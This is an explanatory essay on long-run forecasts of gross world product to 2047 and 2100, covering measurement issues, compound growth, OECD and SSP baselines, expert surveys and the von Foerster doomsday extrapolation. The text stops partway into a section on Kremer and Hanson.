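# Forecasts of Gross World Product in 2047 and 2100, With and Without AI-Driven Growth

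## What gross world product measures and how growth compounds

Gross world product (GWP), or world GDP, is the total value of the final goods and services the world produces in a year. It equals the sum of all countries' gross domestic products. In 2025 it was roughly $118 trillion. Forecasts for later this century differ by factors ranging from a few to a thousand or more. Most of the difference comes from disagreement over whether output will keep growing at 2 to 3 percent a year or artificial intelligence (AI) will take over enough of the work people now do to change how economies grow.

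In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a statistical model to twelve thousand years of output. Many discussions of future growth look at 2047 because it is the median year in which GWP reaches infinity in that model. They look at 2100 because long-run economic projections usually end there.

### What counts as output

Gross world product counts only final goods and services to avoid double counting. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1, the miller sells the flour to a baker for $2, and the baker sells the bread for $4. The three sales add up to $7, but the economy has produced only $4 worth of bread. Statisticians get the $4 figure by adding what each producer contributes beyond the materials it bought: $1, $1 and $2.

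Official definitions of GDP start from this value added. Destatis' *International statistics Gross domestic product, current prices*, a page from Germany's statistical office, defines GDP as the gross value added of all resident producers, plus taxes on products, minus any subsidies not included in the products' value. GDP does not subtract the wear of machines and buildings or the depletion of natural resources, so a country that pumps its oil faster records a higher GDP with no deduction for its smaller reserve. GDP also excludes most unpaid work, such as care within a family.

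### Nominal and real dollars

The dollar value of world output rose 37 percent between 2020 and 2025, from $86.2 trillion to $118.2 trillion, according to the *Statistical Appendix* (April 2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). These figures are nominal, meaning they value each year's output at that year's prices. Real output removes inflation by valuing every year's goods and services at the prices of a single base year.

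Nominal and real growth differ greatly even over five years. Gross world product was $86.2 trillion in 2020, and the IMF's real growth rates for the next five years, at market exchange rates, were 6.5, 3.4, 2.8, 2.9 and 2.9 percent. Those rates bring it to about $103 trillion in 2025, measured in 2020 dollars, a rise of 20 percent. The other $15 trillion of the nominal increase reflects higher prices and movements in exchange rates.

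The GWP questions on Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from its users, are set in 2020 dollars. For 2020, nominal output and output in 2020 dollars are the same number. The World Bank's series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes as FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)*, put 2020 output at $85.9 trillion in its December 2025 version, so $86 trillion is a safe round figure. Growth measured from 2020 looks high because output fell by 3.0 percent in the pandemic and then recovered. On the IMF's rates, real growth averaged about 3.7 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, but 2.5 percent from 2019 to 2025.

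Confusing nominal with real growth causes a small error over a year or two but a large one over a lifetime. The IMF forecasts that nominal gross world product will reach $158.4 trillion in 2031, which implies growth of 5.0 percent a year from 2025. Its forecasts of real growth at market exchange rates for 2026, 2027 and 2031 are between 2.4 and 2.6 percent. From 2025 to 2100, growth of 5 percent a year would multiply output by 39, while growth of 2.5 percent would multiply it by 6.4.

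### Market exchange rates and purchasing power parity

To add up national outputs, a statistician has to convert them into one currency. The simplest way is to use market exchange rates, but these mostly reflect goods and assets that cross borders, and many things do not. If a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $5 in a small Indian city, conversion at the market rate counts the Indian haircut as one sixth of the American one, though the two are much the same.

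Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by converting each currency at the rate that would make a common basket of goods cost the same everywhere. Because prices are generally lower in poorer countries, PPP raises their measured output and the world total. The IMF's PPP figure for 2025 is $210.3 trillion, about 1.8 times its figure at market rates.

| World output, trillions | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
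|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates, current dollars | $86.2 | $118.2 | $126.3 |
| Market exchange rates, 2020 dollars | $86.2 | $103 | $106 |
| PPP, current prices | $140.2 | $210.3 | $222.8 |

The first and last rows come from the IMF's April 2026 table, and the middle row applies the IMF's real growth rates to its 2020 total. The October 2026 forecasts have since raised the first row's figures. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart built on those forecasts, shows world output passing $128 trillion in 2026 at market rates, with the United States at $32.6 trillion and China at $21.6 trillion.

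Revisions of this size are routine, and they often have little to do with how much the world produces. In October 2025, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) projected nominal output of $123.6 trillion for 2026. Six months later the projection was $126.3 trillion, although the IMF's forecast of real growth in 2026 at market rates was still 2.6 percent. Exchange rates cause some of these revisions, because the dollar total changes when currencies move. For its newest projections, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that real effective exchange rates (a currency's value against those of its trading partners, adjusted for prices) stay at their average for the four weeks to August 28, 2026, except for a few currencies tied to the euro.

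The choice between market rates and PPP also changes the growth rate. On the IMF's April figures, emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4 percent in 2025 and advanced economies by 1.9 percent. PPP gives the faster-growing group more weight, so the world grew by 3.4 percent on PPP weights and by 2.9 percent on market-rate weights. News reports normally give the PPP rate, so applying a reported rate to a market-rate total usually mixes two measures. For example, the October forecast in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) uses PPP weights and puts growth at 3.5 percent in 2025, 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027.

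Two GWP forecasts can look far apart, or close together, only because they use dollars from different years. Roodman puts GWP in 2019 at about $74 trillion, and the IMF puts it at $140.6 trillion. Both use PPP, but Roodman counts in 1990 dollars and the IMF in 2019 prices.

### Compound growth and doubling time

An economy that grows by 3 percent a year adds 3 percent of a larger total each time. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at a rate g for t years, it ends at

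Y = Y₀ × (1 + g)^t

With g = 0.03, one year multiplies output by 1.03 and two years multiply it by 1.0609. Twenty-two years multiply it by 1.92. The time it takes to double follows from setting (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and solving for T, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For low rates, 70 divided by the percentage comes close: 35 years at 2 percent, about 23 at 3 percent. The shortcut drifts at high rates. At 30 percent it gives 2.3 years, and the exact answer is 2.6.

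In *The Coming $100 Trillion*, from the polling company Gallup, chairman Jim Clifton attributes to the IMF a figure of $120 trillion for 2025 and reports that Gallup's analysts expect growth of 2.5 percent a year, taking GWP to about $220 trillion by 2050. Over 25 years, that growth rate multiplies GWP by 1.025^25, or about 1.85, which turns $120 trillion into $222 trillion. Clifton does not say whether these are constant dollars, but they must be, since the IMF projects nominal GWP of $158 trillion in 2031, when Gallup's path would reach only $139 trillion.

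Clifton's $120 trillion is slightly high. The IMF's April table gives $118.2 trillion for 2025, and the World Bank series on FRED gives $118.35 trillion in its June 2026 update. The difference is about half a year of ordinary growth, which is negligible over decades, so the next table starts from $120 trillion because it is easy to multiply. The table holds each growth rate fixed. All amounts are in 2025 dollars at market exchange rates.

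| Growth per year | Doubling time | GWP in 2047 | GWP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | $186 trillion | $530 trillion |
| 3% | 23 years | $230 trillion | $1,100 trillion |
| 5% | 14 years | $350 trillion | $4,700 trillion |
| 10% | 7.3 years | $980 trillion | $153,000 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 years | $38,500 trillion | $42 billion trillion |

Multiplying by 0.86 gives a rough conversion to 2020 dollars. The 3 percent path then reaches about $198 trillion in 2047 and $950 trillion in 2100.

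Recent global growth falls between the rates in the first two rows. Individual countries have reached the higher rates for limited periods. The IMF's table shows that China averaged 8.3 percent a year over 2008–17 and Ethiopia 10.1 percent. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI and the economy used 30 percent as the threshold for "explosive growth", and even that rate has a rough recent precedent. Guyana, a South American country of under a million people, began pumping oil from large offshore fields at the end of 2019. Its economy grew by 43.5, 20.1, 63.3, 33.8, 43.8 and 19.3 percent in the years from 2020 to 2025, an average of 36 percent a year, which multiplied its output by about 6.5.

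Guyana's boom is a poor guide to how fast the world economy could grow. Guyana sold newly discovered oil to a global market thousands of times its size, using equipment and expertise from abroad. The world as a whole has no one else to trade with. The IMF also expects the boom to end, with growth falling to 1.1 percent in 2031.

The bottom right cell is an arithmetic result, not a forecast. Shared among ten billion people, $42 billion trillion would be about $4 trillion per person per year. A scenario with 30 percent growth has to specify when that growth stops, because the stopping date affects output in 2100 far more than the starting date does.

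### Why one percentage point matters more by 2100

The economy in the 3 percent row pulls ahead of the one in the 2 percent row by a factor of 1.03/1.02, or just under 1 percent, each year. Its lead grows to 24 percent after 22 years and 108 percent after 75 years. The slower economy takes until 2047 to reach the level the faster one passed in 2040, and by 2100 it is 25 years behind.

Whether annual growth averages 2 or 3 percent makes a fairly minor difference to gross world product in 2047: 24 percent, which is less than the gap between market-rate and PPP totals. By 2100 the higher rate gives a total twice as large, and a forecaster who is unsure of the long-run rate by a point in either direction can only narrow the level to a range whose top is about four times its bottom. Growth of 10 percent rather than 3 would make gross world product four times as large in 2047 and about 140 times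 as large in 2100.

Solving the formula for the growth rate is often more informative. The rate that connects two levels is (Y/Y₀)^(1/t) − 1. For GWP to rise from $120 trillion to $1,000 trillion by 2047, growth would have to average 10.1 percent a year, well above any rate the world economy has achieved. Reaching $1,000 trillion by 2100 would take an average of 2.9 percent, which is close to the present rate. A large forecast for 2100 may therefore assume no acceleration in growth.

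### Exponential and superexponential growth

Every row of the growth table shows exponential growth, meaning that the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. An economy growing at 1 percent a year forever grows exponentially, even though people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". Roodman's example of exponential growth is a virus whose number of carriers doubles every week.

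In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose two economies both start at $120 trillion in 2025 and take 24 years to double for the first time, which is growth of about 2.9 percent a year. After that, the first continues to double every 24 years, while the second's doubling time halves with each doubling.

| World output | Exponential | Superexponential |
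|---|---|---|
| $120 trillion | 2025 | 2025 |
| $240 trillion | 2049 | 2049 |
| $480 trillion | 2073 | 2061 |
| $960 trillion | 2097 | 2067 |
| $1,920 trillion | 2121 | 2070 |

The second economy's growth rate rises from 2.9 percent to 5.9, then 12, then 26 percent. The two economies are identical up to 2049, so an observer in that year with only these 24 years of data could not tell which one they lived in. This is one reason people who suspect superexponential growth look at very long stretches of history.

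The next doubling in the right-hand column takes a year and a half, and the one after that takes nine months. The doubling times, 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, add up to 48 years, so the second economy would double infinitely many times before the end of 2073. No real economy can do that, so a model with this property must become inaccurate at some point before then.

The same thing happens when doubling times shrink more gradually. If the first doubling took 24 years and each later one took 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take 240 years in total. If doubling times shrink slowly enough, however, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at a fixed date. For example, if they are 24 years divided by one, two, three, four and so on (24, 12, 8, 6 years), their sum grows without limit. Roodman's fitted model does reach infinity at a fixed date, with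 a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side of 2047.

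## Projections that assume no AI transformation

Governments, climate researchers and pension planners use long-run baselines in which world economic growth slows. The main median or baseline projections put gross world product in 2100 at roughly three to six times its 2025 level. None of them models AI separately, so any effect of AI enters only through assumptions about ordinary technical progress or the unstated expectations of surveyed experts.

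### How the OECD projects output

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, updates its long-run scenarios every two to three years. The latest edition is the first to cover the whole world and the first to run to 2100. Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, models 139 countries one by one and another 55 in three regional groups. He projects potential output, meaning what an economy can produce when it is neither in a slump nor overheating. For each country,

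Y = K^0.33 × (E × N)^0.67

where K is the stock of capital (including housing), N is the number of people in work, and E is labour efficiency, the part of productivity that capital does not explain. The exponents are the shares of income that go to capital and labour, which Guillemette sets at the same values everywhere. He projects N, K and E separately and then combines them.

To project employment, Guillemette starts with the United Nations' 2024 projections of the population aged 15 to 74. He projects each generation's employment rate from its past rates, so women's employment continues to rise as younger generations replace older ones. He also includes changes to retirement ages that governments have already put into law.

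For capital, he assumes that investment slowly moves each country towards a capital stock worth 3.4 years of output, a historical average among advanced countries. This has a strong consequence. Once the ratio of capital to output settles, the formula becomes

Y = (K/Y)^0.49 × E × N

and output grows only as fast as labour efficiency and employment together. Extra investment can lift a country to a higher level of output, but it cannot keep growth going. Many models in which AI speeds up growth drop this limit, because machines that do people's work would let investment expand the labour supply too.

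That leaves labour efficiency, whose growth in each country is the sum of five terms:

- Global technical progress, at 1 percent a year for every country. Guillemette took this from the average growth of labour efficiency in the advanced G20 economies over about the past 30 years. Editions before 2019 used 1.5 percent.
- Catch-up with the United States, which he treats as the frontier.
- Damage from climate change.
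- The cost of cutting carbon emissions, which is zero in the baseline.
- Momentum, meaning recent growth that the other terms fail to explain. Half of it fades about every six years.

The speed of catch-up depends on the rule of law, openness to the world economy and stable inflation. A country with average scores on these measures closes about 1.3 percent of its remaining gap each year. If it starts at half the American level, catch-up adds about 0.9 percentage points to its growth in the first year, and half of the gap, measured in logarithms, remains after 53 years. Sub-Saharan Africa has the weakest scores and closes only about 0.7 percent of its gap a year. Guillemette holds these scores constant to 2100, so the baseline includes no reforms or institutional collapses. He presents the scenarios as illustrations of long-run pressures and warns against reading them as predictions.

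### Why the OECD's growth rate falls

In the baseline, world growth falls from 2.9 percent a year now to 2.7 percent in the early 2030s and 2.1 percent in the early 2040s. An accompanying article, *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation* (2025), projects growth of about 1.3 percent a year in the second half of the century. Growth in output per person falls from about 2 percent a year to 1¼ percent by 2050 and then stays there.

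Most of the slowdown comes from demography. The growing working-age population now adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth. That contribution shrinks steadily and turns negative in the early 2080s. Growth in output per person slows by less, because population growth slows too.

The end of rapid catch-up accounts for much of the rest of the slowdown in world growth. China now contributes 0.9 percentage points of that growth, almost a third of the total, but is projected to contribute none by the late 2050s. India overtakes it as the largest economy in the mid-2060s, and sub-Saharan Africa's share of world output rises from 3 to 13 percent by 2100, but neither makes up for China's lost contribution. Labour efficiency worldwide is projected to grow by 1.3 percent a year from now to 2050. Technical progress adds 1 point and catch-up adds 0.6, while climate damage subtracts 0.1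 and negative momentum subtracts 0.2.

If the growth rate changes linearly between the dates Guillemette gives, world output multiplies by about 1.7 from 2025 to 2047 and by about 3.4 from 2025 to 2100, which is average growth of about 1.65 percent a year over the 75 years. Starting from $120 trillion, output would reach about $205 trillion in 2047 and $410 trillion in 2100, in 2025 dollars at market exchange rates. These levels are probably a little high, because the OECD weights countries at PPP.

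If technical progress were 1.5 percent a year instead of 1 percent, output in 2100 would be about 45 percent higher, at nearly $600 trillion. The OECD used the 1.5 percent rate before 2019, and Guillemette lowered it to reflect the recent productivity slowdown in rich countries. He assumes that the country-specific causes of that slowdown will persist for a while and then fade, but says this could be wrong in either direction.

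Guillemette considers climate damage the most uncertain part of the projection. In the baseline, the world is 2½ °C warmer in 2100 than before industrialisation, and damage rises from about 1¾ percent of world output today to nearly 9 percent. This lowers annual growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. A second scenario uses a much steeper damage curve from the high end of recent research, with damage rising from 8 percent of output today to 36 percent in 2100. If both paths start from today's actual output, output in 2100 is about a quarter lower with the steeper curve than in the baseline, at roughly $305 trillion.

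A faster move to clean energy avoids some of this damage but lowers output in the meantime. If damage is high and the cost of cutting emissions falls quickly, output is above the baseline from the mid-2040s. If damage is at the median and the cost falls slowly, output is still below the baseline in 2100.

The OECD's often-quoted projection that trend growth will fall from 3 percent to 1.5 percent by 2060 covers only the OECD and G20 countries. It appears in APA's *OECD warns world of slowing economy in 2060* and comes from an earlier edition, apparently the one from 2021. The 2023 edition had growth in the same group slowing from 3 to 1.7 percent by 2060, according to Business Recorder's *OECD sees long-term growth prospects almost halving in major economies*. The 2025 figure of about 1.3 percent after 2050 is for the whole world.

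### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers need output projections because a richer world uses more energy and can afford more protection against climate damage. Most use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five scenarios for how the world might develop. SSP1 describes a turn towards sustainability, SSP2 a continuation of past trends, SSP3 rivalry between regions, SSP4 deepening inequality, and SSP5 rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Modelling teams convert each scenario into projections of population, education and GDP for every country. The world is richest in SSP5 and poorest in SSP3.

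The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria hosts the data and describes the newest release, version 3.2 from May 2025, in *Basic Drivers* (2025). This release replaces projections from 2017 and accounts for the pandemic and other recent shocks. Rob Dellink and four colleagues prepared the GDP figures. World totals exclude countries that the modelling teams did not project, and IIASA cautions that the figures for Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela are too rough to use on their own.

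Dellink (2024) presented the update as a series of steps. The team first rescaled the old pathways to revised 2010 data, then added actual data up to 2021, reran the projections with an updated economic model, and added new population projections. A pathway's GDP in 2100 can therefore change between releases because of revised statistics, even if expected growth stays the same. Anyone comparing an SSP figure with another forecast needs to know which release it comes from.

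*GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, 2024) presents separate GDP projections for the same scenarios, with a focus on education. Its model divides workers into two age groups and four levels of schooling, and each of the eight combinations has its own effect on output. Productivity depends on how educated the workforce is at each age and on how far the country is from the technological frontier. In a model like this, scenarios with more schooling have more growth, and AI is not a separate factor.

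The SSPs have no probabilities attached, so they have no median growth rate, and SSP2 is designed as a middle path, not as the most likely one. Another model, International Futures, gives a rough sense of where the poorer pathways lie. In its central scenario, world growth at market exchange rates averages 2.3 percent a year to 2030 and then falls below 2 percent for the rest of the century. Gross world product in 2100 would then be below about $540 trillion in 2025 dollars. *Modeling transformational policy pathways on low growth and negative growth scenarios* places this scenario closest to SSP3 and SSP4, the two pathways with pessimistic assumptions about development.

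Scenarios can also start from an end point and work backwards. In *Prosperity within Limits*, Chancel, Mohren and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for every country to reach €60,000 of GDP per person by 2100, at 2025 PPP, while warming stays below 2 °C. That income is close to the level of today's richest countries, and for ten billion people it would mean €600 trillion a year. The scenario tests what is possible without estimating how likely it is, but it suggests that catch-up alone would raise world output by a factor of a few, even if every poor country became rich.

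### Growth ranges from experts and from history

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways describe a range of possible futures for this century but do not assign them probabilities. To estimate probabilities for growth, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed experts, using a design described in Christensen (2015). Respondents gave their 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for average annual growth in real GDP per person, for the world and its major regions. They received charts of growth rates from 1900 to 2000 and rated their own expertise.

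The survey's median forecast for growth in output per person was 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, growth has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 1.0 and 3.2 percent. Over 90 years, growth at the bottom of that range would multiply output per person by about 2.4, and growth at the top would multiply it by 17. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared the survey with a statistical analysis of past growth, and both gave much more uncertainty than climate studies had assumed. The paper estimated a more than 35 percent chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in the most severe climate scenario then available. The experts' forecasts may include some allowance for AI, but the survey's central question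 did not separate it out.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, got their range from historical data alone. They used GDP per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017, which together produced 96 percent of world output in 2017. They first smoothed each country's record to remove ups and downs shorter than about 15 years. They then split the logarithm of each country's output per person into two parts:

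y = f + c

Here f is a global path that every country shares, and c is a country's distance from it. In the historical data, the model ties f to the average for OECD members. The growth rate of f drifts slowly around a long-run mean, estimated at 1.9 percent a year. Each country's c tends to return to a typical value, but very slowly, with a median half-life of 233 years. That typical value is well below zero, so a poor country in the model moves towards about half of the rich-country level.

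Estimating all the countries together keeps the projections sensible by pulling outlying forecasts back towards the common path. Extrapolating each country separately gave a median forecast in which South Korea was more than six times as rich as the United States after a century.

The median forecast is that world output per person will grow 2.0 percent a year over the next 100 years, which would multiply it by more than seven. The 67 percent range is 1.1 to 3.0 percent a year. The range for average growth is slightly narrower over 100 years than over 50 because good and bad decades partly cancel out, but the range for the level of output keeps widening as differences in growth compound.

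The next table converts these growth rates into gross world product, starting from $120 trillion in 2025. The figures for the survey and the historical model assume that the population will be about a sixth larger than in 2025 by 2047 and about a quarter larger by 2100. The OECD's growth rates for total and per-person output together imply roughly the same increases. The brackets show two-in-three probability ranges.

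| Projection | Growth per person, per year | GWP in 2047 | GWP in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD baseline, Guillemette | about 1.4% | $205 trillion | $410 trillion |
| Historical model, Müller and colleagues | 2.0% (1.1 to 3.0) | $220 trillion (175 to 270) | $660 trillion (330 to 1,340) |
| Expert survey, Christensen and colleagues | 2.1% (1.0 to 3.2) | $220 trillion (175 to 280) | $710 trillion (320 to 1,590) |

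The conversion is approximate because it applies averages for 90 or 100 years to shorter periods. Müller and colleagues also weight countries by population, which probably raises their world figure slightly above the growth of total output per person, since poorer countries grow faster in their model.

The three central figures for 2047 are within 10 percent of one another. For 2100, the OECD's figure is about 40 percent below the other two because it assumes slower growth in the rich countries. Guillemette's OECD projection sets technical progress at 1 percent a year, based on about the last 30 years, while the historical model has growth in the rich countries return to its average since 1900. The OECD is more optimistic than the historical model about catch-up, with countries converging all the way to the American level and the average country closing half its gap in about 53 years, but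 this does not make up for the slower growth in the rich countries.

Forecasters should prefer a projection near the OECD's if they think the recent slowdown will last, and one closer to $700 trillion if they think it is temporary, like past slowdowns.

### The Resources for the Future projections

The social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, adds up damage over roughly 300 years, so calculating it requires projections beyond 2100. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, built projections for this purpose that treat population, output and emissions as uncertain and linked. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* explains that earlier US government estimates had used five fixed scenarios, which critics faulted for covering too little of the uncertainty.

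*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) based its output projections on the simulated growth paths of Müller, Stock and Watson and on a survey of ten economists in 2019 and 2020, including Daron Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones. To decide how much weight to give each economist, the researchers also asked for low, middle and high estimates on 11 questions whose answers the economists did not know at the time but the researchers could check. Economists scored well if the true answers fell inside their ranges about as often as they should, and if the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. One declined the test, and six of the other nine passed the usual statistical threshold, compared with 25 percent of 530 experts in 49 earlier studies.

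The panel's combined estimate for average annual growth in output per person from 2020 to 2300 runs from −0.6 percent at the 1st percentile to 4.4 percent at the 99th. If growth of 4.4 percent held until 2100, output per person would be 25 times today's, and gross world product would be about $3,800 trillion. That is very large for a projection that assumes no AI transformation, but about a fortieth of what 10 percent growth would produce.

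Rennert and colleagues also limited the most extreme simulated paths. For every period length from 1 to 150 years, they found the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained. Over 50 years, these were 7.0 percent a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They compared these records with outer limits from the expert survey, −0.88 and 5.1 percent a year, and used whichever limit was looser. They moved any path that crossed a limit back to it, which changed less than 1 percent of the simulated values at each end.

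The growth paths were trimmed because the extremes looked absurd. Growth of 5 percent a year until 2300 would raise income per person by a factor of more than 800,000, to over $10 billion a year. No country in the long-run data had grown by more than 3 percent a year for a century.

These projections share people and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent projections would be. Jean Château co-wrote the OECD's 2023 scenarios, helped prepare the GDP data for the newest Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and sat on the Resources for the Future panel. James Stock, who co-wrote the historical model, advised on how to trim its extreme paths. An error in the common view of growth would probably affect all of the projections.

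### How earlier projections have fared

No one can yet check a projection for 2100, but the OECD has lowered its own long-run growth projections considerably. An older study, *Long-run GDP growth framework and scenarios for the world economy*, projected that world output would grow by an average of about 3¾ percent a year from 2005 to 2050. The 2025 baseline implies only about 2.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2050. For both to be right, output would have had to grow by about 5.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2025, and actual growth was far lower.

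A later study, reported in Private Banker International, projected growth of 2.4 percent in the 2050s, about one percentage point above the current baseline for that decade. Guillemette cautions that changes between editions often come from new data and methods and don't necessarily reflect a new view of any country's prospects.

Müller and colleagues tested their model more formally by estimating it on data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened over the following 20 to 40 years. If the forecast ranges were right, a quarter of countries should have landed in the lowest quarter of their range. For the forecasts from 1977, about half did, so the model was too optimistic about many countries. The forecasts from 1987 and 1997 were reasonably accurate.

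Growth along the shared global path was below the median forecast in all six comparisons. The periods overlap heavily, so this is much weaker evidence than six separate misses would be, and every outcome was well inside its forecast range. Still, the errors were in the same direction as the OECD's. Projections that assumed no technological leap have tended to be too high in recent decades, which gives no support to the idea that economists habitually underestimate growth.

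### The case for steady growth and its weak point

The best argument for these projections is the steady growth of the richest countries. Output per person in the OECD rose from about $4,600 in 1900 to $41,500 in 2017, in constant dollars, or 1.9 percent a year. Müller and colleagues found that a constant rate of 1.9 percent fits within their 67 percent range at every date since 1900. For the United States, economists usually trace the same trend back to about 1870.

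American economic growth per person has varied but has never permanently left its historical range. It averaged 1.4 percent a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.2 percent from 1931 to 1960, 2.5 percent from 1961 to 1990 and 1.5 percent after that.

Over the same period, households and factories got electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Each changed how people lived and worked, but none permanently raised the growth rate. Anyone who expects AI to do so has to explain why it differs from these. Another reason not to expect faster growth is that the increase in the number of workers, which lifted world output in the twentieth century, is coming to an end. There is little doubt about the United Nations projections for the next few decades, because most of the workers of 2047 are already alive.

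The weakness of these projections is that their ranges cover only the kind of growth they were estimated from. Müller and colleagues openly assume that the growth process of the past century is a useful starting point for the next one. Their data begin in 1900, when the richest countries had already industrialised, so unlike much longer records, they contain no example of the frontier moving from one growth rate to a much higher one.

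The historical data also provide little information about how far the growth trend itself might drift. The three economists' estimates of the parameter that controls this drift were nearly the same as the values they had assumed before looking at the data, and the width of the forecast range depends heavily on that assumption. Shifting it towards half as much drift narrowed the range for world growth from 1.1–3.0 percent to 1.5–2.9 percent, while shifting it towards one and a half times as much widened the range to 0.7–3.1 percent. Even then, the top of the range rose by only 0.1 percentage points and remained far below explosive growth.

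The Resources for the Future projections also trim growth paths that exceed past records, and a century in which AI changed how economies grow would break those records. The trimming affects so few paths that it makes little difference to estimates of the cost of carbon. But it means that the effectively zero chance these projections give to explosive growth reflects how the researchers built them, rather than a finding about AI.

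A person who gives a change in growth some chance should use these projections differently, although none of this makes such a change likely. Suppose someone puts 90 percent probability on the historical model and 10 percent on world growth of 10 percent a year until 2100, which gives $153,000 trillion in the earlier growth table. Their median for 2100 rises by only about a tenth, to a little over $700 trillion, but their average rises about twentyfold, to roughly $16,000 trillion, nearly all of it from the fast-growth case.

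## Extrapolating ten thousand years of accelerating growth

The historical model's data begin in 1900, but estimates of the world's population and output go back thousands of years earlier and show that growth has sped up enormously. Several researchers have fitted equations to this longer record and extrapolated them. Some of the best-fitting equations reach infinity within decades, which is impossible, so the dispute is over what, if anything, they imply about this century.

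### The population doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) forecast in *Doomsday* that the human population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Most models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth, and fruit flies in milk bottles do eventually stop multiplying. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate on a larger scale and protect itself better against nature, so its growth rate may rise with its size.

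The equation for this kind of growth is

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s × y^B. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

To see where this leads, put everything involving y on one side, which gives y^−(1+B) dy = s dt. Integrating from a starting size y₀ gives

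y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − sBt

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so if B is positive it reaches zero at a definite date, y₀^(−B)/(sB) years after the start. For y^(−B) to shrink to zero, y has to grow without limit. If T is the number of years left until that date, then

y = (sBT)^(−1/B)  and  growth rate = 1/(BT)

This is hyperbolic growth. The annual growth rate depends only on B and the time left. If B is 1, it is 1 percent a century before the end, 10 percent ten years before, and 100 percent one year before.

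Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and discarded those that seemed to be copied from others. The best fit was a population of 179 billion divided by T^0.99, which corresponds to a B of about 1.01. Typical errors were around 7 percent. The end date came out at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, plus or minus 5.5 years. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), which calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. The press still covered the prediction, with headlines such as Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

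The article has plenty of jokes. Its formula puts the first lone human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and it says our great-great-grandchildren will not starve because they "will be squeezed to death". But it also seriously claims that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The article calls for governments to hold population constant, which it says would mean cutting the birth rate roughly in half.

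In October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion. The actual figure is a little over 8 billion. The next table compares the formula with the population series that Roodman (2020) compiled in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind his model of world output.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual population |
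|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2019 | 24.8 billion | 7.6 billion |

Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. But population stayed above the formula's forecast until about 1990, because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday. In Roodman's series, it was about 2 percent below the forecast by then, well within the formula's usual error. So for roughly 25 years after growth began to slow, anyone checking only the level of population would have thought the forecast was doing well.

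The forecast failed because the population's growth rate stopped rising with its size. Women had 4.97 children on average in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20, so the halving that von Foerster wanted happened, while the world was getting richer and better at feeding itself. The margin of 5.5 years measured how closely past estimates fitted the curve and assumed that the curve would continue to apply, so it could not reflect the risk that the relationship would end.

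### Kremer's inventors and Hanson's growth modes

The economist Michael Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation in 1993, building on earlier work by the demographer Ronald Lee. More people produce more inventions, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Better technology then produces more food, which for most of history led to larger populations rather than higher incomes.

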